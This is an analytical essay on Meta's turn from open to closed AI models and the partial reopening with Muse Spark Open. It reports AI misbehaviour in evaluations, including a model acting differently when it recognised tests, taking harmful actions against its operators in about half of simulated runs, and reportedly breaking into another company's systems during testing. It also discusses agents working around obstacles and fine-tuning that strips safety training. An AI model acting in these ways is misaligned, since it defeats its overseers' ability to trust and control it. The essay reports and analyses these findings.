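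It is closer to Zuckerberg's 2023 remarks that Meta would reconsider its approach if it got close to superintelligence, which he then thought was probably a long way off. By July 2025 he thought superintelligence was in sight, so by his own earlier account it was time to reconsider.

Zuckerberg also dropped his 2024 argument that spreading AI widely was itself a defence against misuse. He still favoured giving people powerful AI, but a company can give everyone a superintelligent assistant without publishing its weights, and he did not claim that publishing them would make anyone safer.

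### What Zuckerberg told investors

On the call, Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its spending. "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," Zuckerberg replied. He said Meta had always released some models openly and not others, and that he expected it to keep publishing leading ones.

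Zuckerberg then gave two reasons why Meta might withhold more models. The first was that some were becoming so big that few outsiders could use them, and Meta would "wrestle with" whether publishing those was useful or was "primarily helping competitors". The second was that as developers approached real superintelligence, there would be "a whole different set of safety concerns", which he had written about that morning.

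That was consistent with his 2024 hedge, but the worry about competitors was at least a change of emphasis. He had played down that concern to Patel, but now he told investors that publishing a very large model might mostly help competitors. He gave investors this business reason before he mentioned safety.

One of Zuckerberg's examples of rapid progress also seems inconsistent with the new caution. He said teams inside Meta had adapted Llama 4 to build agents that could improve Facebook's algorithm, though only in small numbers so far. Anyone outside the European Union could already download Llama 4 and try something similar.

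### What reporters inferred

Several journalists read the letter as the start of a retreat from open models. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) suggested that the pursuit of superintelligence "could mean" Meta played down open source. A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2025) went further and called the letter a "critical pivot" after Zuckerberg's strong push on Llama.

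In Fortune, Nolan connected the letter to the Patel interview, though without naming the podcast. She paraphrased Zuckerberg as saying that a significant change in AI capabilities might make it unsafe to release a model openly. This is a fair summary of his 2024 remark, and the link is reasonable, but in the letter Zuckerberg did not refer to the interview or suggest that any model had met the condition he described there.

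Nolan also wrote that Meta's AI "may soon be too powerful to be left open to the world", a stronger claim than any in the letter. She listed AI becoming a force for replacing large parts of society among the risks behind Zuckerberg's caution. In the letter, Zuckerberg tied that risk to what people choose to use superintelligence for, not to publishing weights, and it could just as easily come true with closed models.

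The journalists were right, however, that Meta was moving toward closed models. By late August, Wang's team was considering a closed replacement for Behemoth, according to press reports. In December 2025, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Meta was working on a successor to Llama, code-named Avocado, and might keep it closed. These reports relied on unnamed sources, and Meta had not announced a decision.

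### Muse Spark launches closed

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It first ran the Meta AI app and website, then reached WhatsApp, Instagram and Meta's other products over the following weeks. Outside developers could use it only through a private preview for selected partners. Kahn pointed out that this made it even more proprietary than rivals' closed models, which anyone could pay to use.

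Muse Spark was also much closer to the best models than Llama 4 had been. It scored 89.5 per cent on the hardest GPQA science questions, compared with 92.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 92.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 94.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Life After Llama* reports that it came fourth on an index of ten tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

Meta did not explain the decision that day. Its main announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), mentioned the private preview and added that "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Its longer technical post, *Introducing Muse Spark: Scaling Towards Personal Superintelligence* (2026), did not discuss open weights. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models.

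One reason Zuckerberg had given investors, that a model might be too big for outsiders to run, did not apply to Muse Spark, which Meta described as "small and fast by design". His remaining reasons concerned competitors and safety.

*Life After Llama*, also written from outside Meta, interprets the closed release as a business move that positioned Meta to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for corporate customers.

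### The safety results

In the technical post, Meta said Muse Spark was "within safe margins" in every category of extreme risk it had measured, "given its deployment context". That assessment applies to Muse Spark as a chatbot on Meta's own servers, with filters and monitoring that Meta controls.

The detailed results are in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta referred to such a report at the launch, but the report is dated 28 April. Under its April 2026 framework, Meta rated the model without safeguards as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. It rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower. None of Meta's launch-day posts mentioned the high rating.

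Meta was inconsistent about how strong the evidence was. In one place it took a precautionary position, writing that it was "unable to rule out" that the model could materially contribute to an attack. In another it stated as a finding that the model was demonstrating such capabilities.

Some of the tests closely resemble Patel's smallpox example. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in laboratory experiments with viruses. Two similar tests cover molecular biology and dangerous human pathogens. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), published in June, compares Muse Spark with two open-weight models, Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model:

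| Accuracy | Llama 4 Maverick | Kimi K2.5 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 26.1% | 41.6% | 49.7% |
| Molecular biology | 41.2% | 45.1% | 54.4% |
| Human pathogens | 44.9% | 53.8% | 55.7% |

Muse Spark did nearly twice as well at virology as the best model Meta had published. Meta judged that Muse Spark substantially outperformed human experts in biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, though only on written questions.

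The gap to other companies' open models was smaller. Meta also tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-source models on the difficult steps in acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon, which it called "bottlenecks". On the biological steps, the best of the three scored 56.3 per cent and Muse Spark 50.0. They tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation, and Muse Spark led by 66.7 to 53.3 on the chemical steps. Someone who cares only about marginal risk could argue that publishing Muse Spark would have added little. That argument carried less weight under Meta's April 2026 rules than under the old ones.

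In the setting Meta tested, the finished chatbot refused or safely answered 98 per cent of dangerous requests on BioTIER, compared with 75.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 59.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure in Meta's framework was 80 per cent. Meta credited the chatbot's behaviour partly to filters around the finished product, as well as to filtering the training data and training the model to behave safely. It also watched for users who kept making such requests.

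Only the filtered training data would still offer much protection after an open release. Even with that filtering, Meta could not rule out high risk once it removed the other safeguards.

### What Meta did not test

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment because it assumed "a threat model of a user without access to model weights". That assumption is sensible for a closed model, but it also means Meta had not run the retraining test that its framework requires for an open release.

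Meta thought Muse Spark might also help highly skilled groups develop new kinds of biological weapons, but it postponed a full assessment of that risk until a future release required one. It concentrated on the outcomes most relevant to a chatbot.

The report argues for releasing Muse Spark inside Meta's products and assumes that the weights will stay private. Safety may still have played a part in keeping them private. Meta tested a version that it had never trained to refuse, which gives a rough idea of what people would get by removing the refusals. If that version was already high risk, Meta could fairly conclude that a retrained copy would be no safer.

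Meta rated the risk moderate or lower in the framework's other two areas, hacking and loss of control. Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent of the hacking challenges in Cybench at the first attempt, while Anthropic had reported 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

On loss of control, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a near-final version of Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. The model would identify a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reason that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. This is close to Patel's 2024 question about a lying model, although Apollo did not show that Muse Spark lied when it thought nobody was watching.

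Meta followed this up and found signs that awareness of being tested had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. It decided this was no reason to delay the release. In a separate simulation that gives a model a chance to act against its operators, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta still rated the risk moderate or lower because it did not think the model was capable enough to escape human control.

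### Wang's explanation

Wang first spoke publicly about Muse Spark in May, on the Core Memory podcast episode *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*. BestHub's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, which appears to summarise the same interview, reports that he said Meta kept the model closed because it had triggered safety checks in biochemistry, hacking and loss of control. He added that opening later models would depend on whether they passed rigorous evaluations.

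Wang was more specific on Bloomberg's technology programme, where he said the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly around biology, and that a number of other risks were elevated. Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy* quotes him and adds, in its own words, that Meta could not safely contain the risks in an open release. It also reports his view that rival labs were running into the same problem.

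The quoted words describe a test result, and the two summaries say Meta kept the model closed because of it. Since the summaries agree and there is no obvious reason for anyone to have invented this explanation, Wang very probably did give safety as the reason.

Meta's published results support Wang on biology. They fit less well with the list in BestHub's summary, because Meta rated the risks of hacking and loss of control moderate or lower. Wang was talking about early training, so some warnings may have gone away after further tests, or the summary may be imprecise.

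Wang knew the results firsthand because he was one of the two executives responsible for the model's risk rating. But he was not neutral, since he had reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model in July 2025, about when Meta began rebuilding its training methods for the Muse series. Any biological test on Muse Spark came later, so safety can't explain why Meta's leaders first became interested in closed models, unless they expected such a result.

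The biology rating could still explain Meta's decision about this model. If Meta was undecided in early 2026, with business reasons on both sides, a high rating would have settled the matter, because Meta's own framework allowed it to publish a high-risk model only if the safeguards could withstand retraining. If Meta had already decided to stay closed, the rating would have changed nothing, and Wang could have offered it afterwards as a more respectable reason. Both accounts fit what Meta published, though the first fits Wang's words better and the second is more consistent with Meta's silence at the launch.

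### The later versions

On 3 June Meta reported on Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of the model work together on a hard problem. Meta kept the original Muse Spark's high rating for biology and chemistry without safeguards, and wrote that the mode did not introduce "qualitatively new risk vectors". The phrase resembles Zuckerberg's "qualitative change", but Meta was comparing the mode only with the original Muse Spark.

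Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July and was the first version that developers in general could use, through a public preview of a paid interface. They could connect it to their own tools and give it long tasks, so Meta based its assessment on that riskier setting. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) repeats the high rating for biology and chemistry and adds hacking as a second area in which Meta could not rule out high risk without safeguards. The score on Cybench, a hacking test, had risen from 65.4 to 92.9 per cent in three months. On CyScenarioBench, a much harder hacking test, the model still succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-5.5.

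Version 1.1 behaved better in other ways, acting harmfully 1.1 per cent of the time in the simulation where the first version had done so almost half the time. Meta again judged that its safeguards, including new ones designed for the paid interface, reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

These results gave Meta a stronger safety argument for withholding the weights than it had in April, but Meta did not use it. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), covers the model's abilities, safety tests and availability, but does not mention open weights or the hope of publishing a later version.

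Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, recorded the next update on 5 August. This version had extra training in programming, and Meta again sold it through its paid interface. Five days later, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) still described Muse Spark as proprietary. In April Meta had hoped to open "future versions" of the model, but the first two numbered versions both launched closed.

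## Which models did Meta open and withhold from August 2026, and why?

On 10 August 2026, Meta published the weights of a new model for the first time in more than a year. In October it also opened a version of Muse Spark, but launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as closed products. Alexandr Wang reportedly gave the general reason that Meta does not usually open its most advanced technology.

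| Model | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Closed at first, opened on 15 October as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open from the start |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed at launch, with no decision on opening them |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed |

### A small model first

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta reduced this to less than 20 gigabytes, partly by compressing each weight to four bits, so the model runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta said Muse Glimmer beat two open models of similar size, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, on half of about two dozen tests.

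Meta trained Glimmer, an open model, on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models. This is a form of distillation, and it passed some of the closed models' abilities to Glimmer. Meta had rated Muse Spark high risk for biology and chemistry without safeguards, but a model as small as Glimmer can store much less specialised knowledge, and Meta could choose which outputs to train it on.

Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* quotes Meta as saying it is releasing the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. The licence does not limit the size of a user's business or what the model can be used for, which makes it less restrictive than any previous Llama licence.

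Axios reported that Meta also promised to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". This was a bigger commitment, because Muse Spark 1.2 was five days old and the latest version of Meta's flagship, so Meta would be opening roughly the best model it had on sale.

### What Zuckerberg's essay promised

Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone* the same day. He wrote that "Meta continues to be strongly supportive of open source", in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He thought restricting open models would be a mistake. He added that, now that Meta Superintelligence Labs was up and running, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon".

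In this passage, Zuckerberg attributed the gap since Llama 4 to organisational reasons. Three months earlier, Wang had reportedly said that Meta kept Muse Spark closed because of its safety tests. Both explanations could be true, since a laboratory still setting up its tests is poorly placed to publish anything. But Zuckerberg did not say here that any earlier model had been too dangerous to open, or what would make a later one too dangerous. The limits he set were the word "some" and the release criteria that Meta's board was to approve.

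Zuckerberg also returned to the balance of power, a reason for publishing weights that he had left out of his July 2025 letter. He called it "inherently problematic" to think AI so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power could be safe. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing. Someone who believes this will want strong evidence before withholding a model, because withholding it adds to the centralization he fears most.

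But most of the distribution he described does not require open weights. He promised free versions for billions of people and an auction to set the price for those who wanted more computing power. Meta can run such an auction only for models on servers it controls. A person with a free account can use the AI but can't inspect it, alter it or keep the same version if Meta replaces it. In 2024 Zuckerberg had complained to Patel about being similarly dependent on Apple and Google.

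Zuckerberg also defended distillation, after the Trump administration had vowed to stop Chinese companies from using it on American models. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote his principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". If everyone may train on a closed model's answers, closing the model slows the spread of its abilities but doesn't stop it. Closing a model works better for dangerous abilities than for ordinary ones, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon gives an imitator nothing to copy on that subject.

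### The critics, and a break-in during testing

404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg posts deranged 6,500 word essay about giving everyone AI superintelligence* dismissed the essay as a defence of Meta against a backlash to AI and to the company's practices. The commentary *The Future is for Everyone Meta* makes a more substantial objection, that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also require independent audits, regulate high-risk uses or make companies liable for the harm their products cause. This criticism is fair, and it applies to open weights too, because an outside auditor could examine a model before Meta published it and the public would still get the model if it passed.

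Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI. Lane thought shared access would help protect voting and benefits systems from AI-assisted hacking, an argument close to Zuckerberg's. But he said that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the AI was fully open.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far smarter than people. He wanted governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Aguirre pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. Days before the essay, Meta had confirmed that its model had entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another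 company during testing* (August 2026).

Such an incident would be harder to put right if the weights were already public, because Meta could not retrain other people's copies.

Still, the break-in had no visible effect on which models Meta opened or withheld. Meta opened Glimmer within days, confirmed in September that it still planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, and opened it in October. Chan and Ortutay report no change of plan, and Meta did not mention the break-in when it announced Muse Spark Open. The break-in might have led to extra tests or repairs inside the company.

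### Muse Spark 1.3

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, and Wang called it the company's biggest jump in performance so far. Wang thought it wrote better code than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, beat every Chinese model then available and could compete with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin warned that such comparisons are hard to check.

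Meta had not decided whether to publish this model's weights. So in early September it apparently either had no firm rule that its best model must stay closed or was not ready to announce one.

The strongest open models came from China. If Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of all of them, as Wang's comparison suggested, publishing it would have given everyone a stronger model than any they could already download. Under the marginal reading of the safety condition, releasing such a model calls for more caution than releasing one that trails a few open rivals.

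### Muse Wonder

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published six weeks later on 12 October, presents Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as the company's most capable models. Developers could use Wonder through Meta's paid interface or its programming agent, Muse Code, but only Muse Code subscribers could use Wonder Full. Meta also planned to use Wonder to run parts of its personal agent, Muse, starting with paying users.

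Meta did not say that day whether it would publish the weights, as Constantin noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026). Three days later it opened the older Muse Spark 1.2 and left Wonder closed.

One of Meta's experiments with Wonder is relevant to the idea of a qualitative change. The company wanted to know why two models with similar test scores can differ so much on unfamiliar work. It tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder Full on the kinds of tasks Meta had concentrated on in the later stages of training and on kinds it had not targeted, letting the models reason for different lengths of time.

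Both models did better on the unfamiliar tasks when they could reason for longer. Wonder Full also did better on these tasks than its score on the familiar ones would predict, based on the trend for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta attributed this to Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model, whose later training carried over to more kinds of work.

Meta presented the result as good news for people who want a versatile assistant. The result also makes a model's risks harder to predict, because if abilities that nobody trained for improve faster than expected, good results on a few dangerous subjects are less reassuring about the rest. This is still an improvement in degree rather than an ability that no earlier model had, and Meta did not describe it as a danger.

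Wonder also has what Meta calls Active Focus, a tendency to keep pursuing a difficult goal, try other approaches and work through whatever blocks it. This makes an agent useful, but some obstacles are there to stop it. Pogorelec (2026) reported on the protections for agents of this kind in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. Meta says Wonder checks with the user before it takes important actions, but anyone who had the weights could train it not to.

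These protections mainly concern an agent that oversteps while working for an honest user, but the framework's biology rating depends on how much a model could help a dishonest one. In July Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high risk in both biology and hacking before safeguards. Wonder is at least two steps beyond that model, so judging by the trend, it is probably at least as capable in both fields. That would justify caution about releasing the weights even if Meta had no other reason to withhold them.

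Keeping Wonder closed lets Meta filter requests and watch for misuse. Zuckerberg's privacy plans could make misuse harder to spot. He wants personal agents to have a private mode in which, Axios reported, even Meta cannot see what users do. Automatic filters might still work in that mode, but Meta's staff could not investigate a suspicious series of requests.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October and called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. It has 816 billion parameters in total and uses 42 billion of them for each fragment of text. That makes it twice the size of Llama 3.1 405B, though it uses about a tenth as many parameters at a time. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes the release as a change of direction. That was true for Muse Spark, but Meta had launched Wonder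 as a closed model three days earlier.

A small group that can afford two expensive desktop computers could run the model in private. Meta ran it on two Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model would take up about 1,630 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the pair must have held a compressed copy, which would take up 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. At that size, the active weights come to 42 gigabytes, and each computer can read 1,200 gigabytes of memory a second. One machine's memory speed would therefore allow about 28 word fragments a second, which is faster than most people read.

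Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, summarized Meta's comparison of Muse Spark Open with other open models. On JobBench, a test of agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, while the American models Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 31.1 and 27.2. The Chinese models were better at programming. Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 also beat Muse Spark Open's 76.4. Muse Spark Open came first on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can choose among 220 software tools, with a score of 89.2.

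These results partly support the argument that the release added little risk, because attackers who wanted help with code could already download a stronger model. The lead in using tools weakens that argument, since multi-step attacks depend on that skill. None of these tests covers biology, where Meta had found the highest risk in Muse Spark.

### How did Muse Spark become safe enough to publish?

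In October, Meta published the weights of a later version of Muse Spark, though it had been unable to rule out that earlier versions were high risk without safeguards. Meta first gave the model extra safety training, which according to Riley was meant to keep it safe without the protections around Meta's own services.

But the framework Meta used in July defined high risk by what a model can do, so teaching a model to refuse does not lower that rating. It can lower only the risk that remains after safeguards, and for an open model Meta had promised to take into account attackers who retrain it. Muse Spark Open could therefore have passed in three ways.

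Meta may have tested the model's abilities more closely and found them below the high-risk level. "Cannot rule out" is a precaution, and further tests can settle the doubt. Or Meta may have rated the model high risk but concluded that its new safeguards survive retraining. Casper and colleagues would doubt this, and it would be an important technical result if true. Or Meta may have changed the thresholds when it renamed the framework.

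The announcement does not show which of these happened. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and leaves the details to the model card and the promised evaluation report. It does not mention a test of a retrained copy.

Meta also made retraining easier. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains that the release came with support for fine-tuning on example answers and for reinforcement learning. Many developers use PyTorch to train models. Honest developers need such tools to adapt a model, which is much of the reason to have its weights, but the same tools can also be used to undo its safety training.

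The model's size gives some protection. Retraining every weight usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or roughly 13,000 gigabytes for this model, so an attacker would have to rent many processors. Cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, so the cost would deter a casual user more than a determined group.

### The licence and European law

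Muse Spark Open has stricter terms than Glimmer. Its Muse Model License lets developers adapt the model and build it into their own software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Products must display "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence forbids military use and use in critical infrastructure.

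The revenue clause covers only companies that resell access to the model, so it fits Zuckerberg's stated reason for the old 700-million-user limit better than that limit did. The ban on military use could have a safety purpose, but Meta can't enforce it on a private computer any better than it could with Llama.

*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) suggests a legal motive for opening one model and closing the other. It argues that the European Union's AI Act rewards this split by excusing open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful ones.

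Meta may not gain much from this exemption. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 42 billion active parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 40 trillion word fragments. Meta had already used more than 30 trillion for Llama 4, so Muse Spark Open could fall on either side. The exemption also covers only open-source models, and a licence that forbids whole fields of use may not qualify as open source. The law might have made opening Muse Spark a little more attractive, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason.

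### Wang's general rule

Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports Wang's explanation for the split, citing Bloomberg. In Kitson's paraphrase, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of "security and performance", but wants to keep offering high-quality open alternatives. Sina's headline, *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), states more flatly that Meta will not open its strongest models but will keep releasing excellent open ones.

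Kitson's article paraphrases, so it is a weak guide to the exact words, which matter here. It also makes at least one mistake, reporting that Meta had given no performance data for Wonder when Meta had compared it with other frontier models on launch day. "Security" may well mean safety, because the article comes from Business AM, a Belgian outlet, and Dutch and French each use a single word for both. "Performance" could mean that Meta does not want to give away its lead, or that the largest models work poorly on other people's equipment.

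Even so, the two reports agree that Wang presumes Meta will keep its best model closed. When Zuckerberg spoke to Patel in 2024, he presumed Meta would open its models unless one showed some troubling change. Wang's rule can keep a harmless model closed, because a company always has a best model, even in a year when none of its models is dangerous.

The rule can also allow the release of a dangerous model. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's newest flagship when it launched on 5 August. Meta published its weights 71 days later, after Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder had overtaken it. Any help the model could give someone making a weapon in August was still available in October, unless the extra safety training prevented it. Being overtaken does not by itself change whether Zuckerberg's condition applies to a model.

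A delay has some value for safety. Meta had ten weeks to see how people misused the closed version, and defenders could use a stronger model by the time attackers had the weights of the weaker one. This fits Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that stronger AI can protect against weaker AI, though that argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology.

Wang's rule might also be a summary of separate safety decisions. If each of Meta's best models is found to be high risk in testing, the company will "generally" keep its best model closed, and Wang could be describing that pattern without having adopted a rule. His reported remarks in May that later releases would depend on evaluations fit this reading, as does the word "generally", which allows exceptions. The reference to performance fits less well, because the safety condition doesn't treat performance as a reason to withhold a model.

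On the evidence so far, Wang's statement looks more like a new default than an application of the old condition. Meta may still apply the old condition as a second test for models that are no longer its best. Muse Spark Open had to meet the framework's thresholds before release, even though it was second-best. The clearest test would come if Meta found that its strongest model was safe to publish. Safety would then be no obstacle to opening it under the 2024 condition, but Meta would probably still keep it closed under Wang's rule.

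### Zuckerberg on other companies' secrets

Kitson contrasts the closed release of Wonder with Zuckerberg's suggestion on the Sources podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The release and the remark conflict less than they seem to, because a secret model is one that only its developer can use. Wonder's weights are private, but anyone willing to pay can use the model.

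The remark does mark a change in what Zuckerberg asks of a developer. In 2024 he told Patel that other developers did not want a few companies with closed models to act as gatekeepers. If the danger is only secrecy, a closed model that the public can rent is acceptable. Meta's rivals were already renting out closed models when he made the original argument.

Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants it to stay centred in the United States. According to Kitson, Wang expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed foreign adoption of its core principles. In 2024, Patel worried that China would use an open American model to catch up. Wang's view makes sense if the models that matter most in that race are the ones Meta keeps closed.

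He evidently thinks that race is well advanced. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (24 November 2026) reports his view that the next year will be critical. Zuckerberg said in 2023 that Meta would reconsider its openness if AI ever got close to superintelligence. A rule that keeps the most advanced model closed would cover the first superintelligent model when it was finished, but would stop covering it once Meta built a successor.

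## Can business reasons explain the turn to closed models?

Business reasons explain most of what Meta did. It gave its models away when it sold almost no access to them, and stopped releasing them openly as it prepared to charge for access. Muse Spark Open is harder to explain this way, because Meta published that large and useful model three months after it began selling access to the series. But the release probably put little revenue at risk.

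### Why give an expensive model away?

A company can profit from giving away technology it paid for if it uses that technology to make its products and does not sell it. Meta was in that position with Llama because it earned most of its money from advertising.

One return Zuckerberg expected from open release was lower running costs, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 he gave a saving of 10 per cent as an example. In April 2025 he explained in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* that as more developers use Llama, Nvidia puts more effort into making its chips run Llama well, which lowers Meta's own costs.

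Such savings can be smaller than they first appear. Meta released Muse Spark Open with new code that made individual operations up to 3.95 times as fast, but made the whole system only 3 per cent faster on one AMD processor.

Zuckerberg also hoped that Llama would become a shared standard, as Meta's server designs had, but this worked less well. He told Stratechery that companies he had expected to save training costs by adopting Llama had started building their own models instead.

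Users can also switch models more easily than server designs. Patel made this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, arguing that a developer who had built software around DeepSeek could easily switch it to Llama 4. Zuckerberg answered that models carry their makers' values. That is a reason to prefer American models, but it isn't evidence that anyone is tied to one. Meta now relies on easy switching itself. On its *Muse Spark 1.3* product page, it invites developers to switch software written for OpenAI's service to Meta's.

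The third benefit was freedom from other companies' control. Zuckerberg told Stratechery that games and apps on Facebook's platform made up about 20 per cent of the company's business when it went public in 2012. People then moved to phones, where Apple did not allow a platform inside an app, and that business had little future. By publishing Llama, Meta meant to free other developers from such control too, but by 2026 Chinese companies were already offering those developers open models.

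### What made openness more expensive

In April 2025 Zuckerberg said that selling access to models would be "pretty low on the list" of uses for Meta's processors. On 9 July 2026 Meta launched a paid interface for Muse Spark 1.1. Quartz (2026) described this as the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its AI models. Developers paid $1.25 per million word fragments they sent to the model and $4.25 per million they received. Zuckerberg put these prices at roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models.

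Meta began charging consumers as well. UncoverAlpha, an investor newsletter, lists paid versions of the Muse agent at $20 and $100 a month. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that releasing a model openly would be a harder decision if the model became more of the product, and Meta was now selling its model as a product.

Once Meta sells access to a model with open weights, it competes with other hosts that did not pay to train the model. Meta lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and many others as hosts for Llama. These companies spread Llama at little cost to Meta while Meta had no comparable service of its own. Fortune gave competition from other hosts, along with the risk that rivals will copy or adapt the technology, as a reason most leading laboratories keep their models private.

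Rivals did build on Llama. In January 2025, DeepSeek published two models it had made by training Llama on answers from its reasoning model, R1. Meta lost little, since it wasn't selling Llama and could study the results like everyone else. Two months earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work, which embarrassed Meta but didn't cost it sales.

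Open weights also deprive Meta of data. Nick Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, points out that when copies of a model run elsewhere, Meta does not learn what people ask or where the model fails. Meta evidently values this information, since it gives developers who let it use their data a discount of more than 90 per cent on Muse Spark 1.3, charging them $0.10 and $0.20 per million word fragments. Meta may also be using the low price to attract customers.

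Cost is another possible reason. Meta's capital spending, mostly on data centres and their equipment, was about $39 billion in 2024. Patience reports that by August 2026 Meta had raised the low end of its forecast for the year to $130 billion. Its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, had fallen 91 per cent in a year. These figures cover more than training language models, because the same data centres also serve advertising and recommendations.

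Larger bills put pressure on Meta to find new revenue, but they do not determine whether it should publish a finished model. As Patience notes, every developer has already paid for training by the time it makes that choice. The choice therefore depends on how much the developer would give up by publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose sales, but Patience thinks Meta gave up almost nothing by publishing Muse Glimmer because it was never going to sell much access to a model that small.

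### A worked example

Suppose Meta spends $10 billion a year running its models in its own products. If it publishes the weights and outside improvements cut this cost by 10 per cent, it saves $1 billion a year.

Suppose Meta also sells access to developers at its listed prices. If they send three word fragments for every one they get back, they pay an average of $2 per million fragments. Suppose half of this is profit after the cost of running the model, and half of Meta's developer customers move to other hosts once the weights are public. Those hosts pay Meta nothing. All these numbers are invented except Meta's prices and Zuckerberg's 10 per cent.

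| Yearly sales of access if closed | Sales lost by opening | Profit lost | Running costs saved | Net effect of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $1 billion | Gain of $1 billion |
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $1 billion | Gain of $0.75 billion |
| $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | No change |
| $12 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | Loss of $2 billion |

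In the first row, which resembles 2024, Meta gains by publishing. That gain disappears when sales to outsiders reach $4 billion, or 40 per cent of Meta's own running costs. If sales and running costs both double, the better choice stays the same, so growth in Meta's AI operations does not by itself favour closed models. Closing becomes more attractive when sales to outsiders grow faster than Meta's own use.

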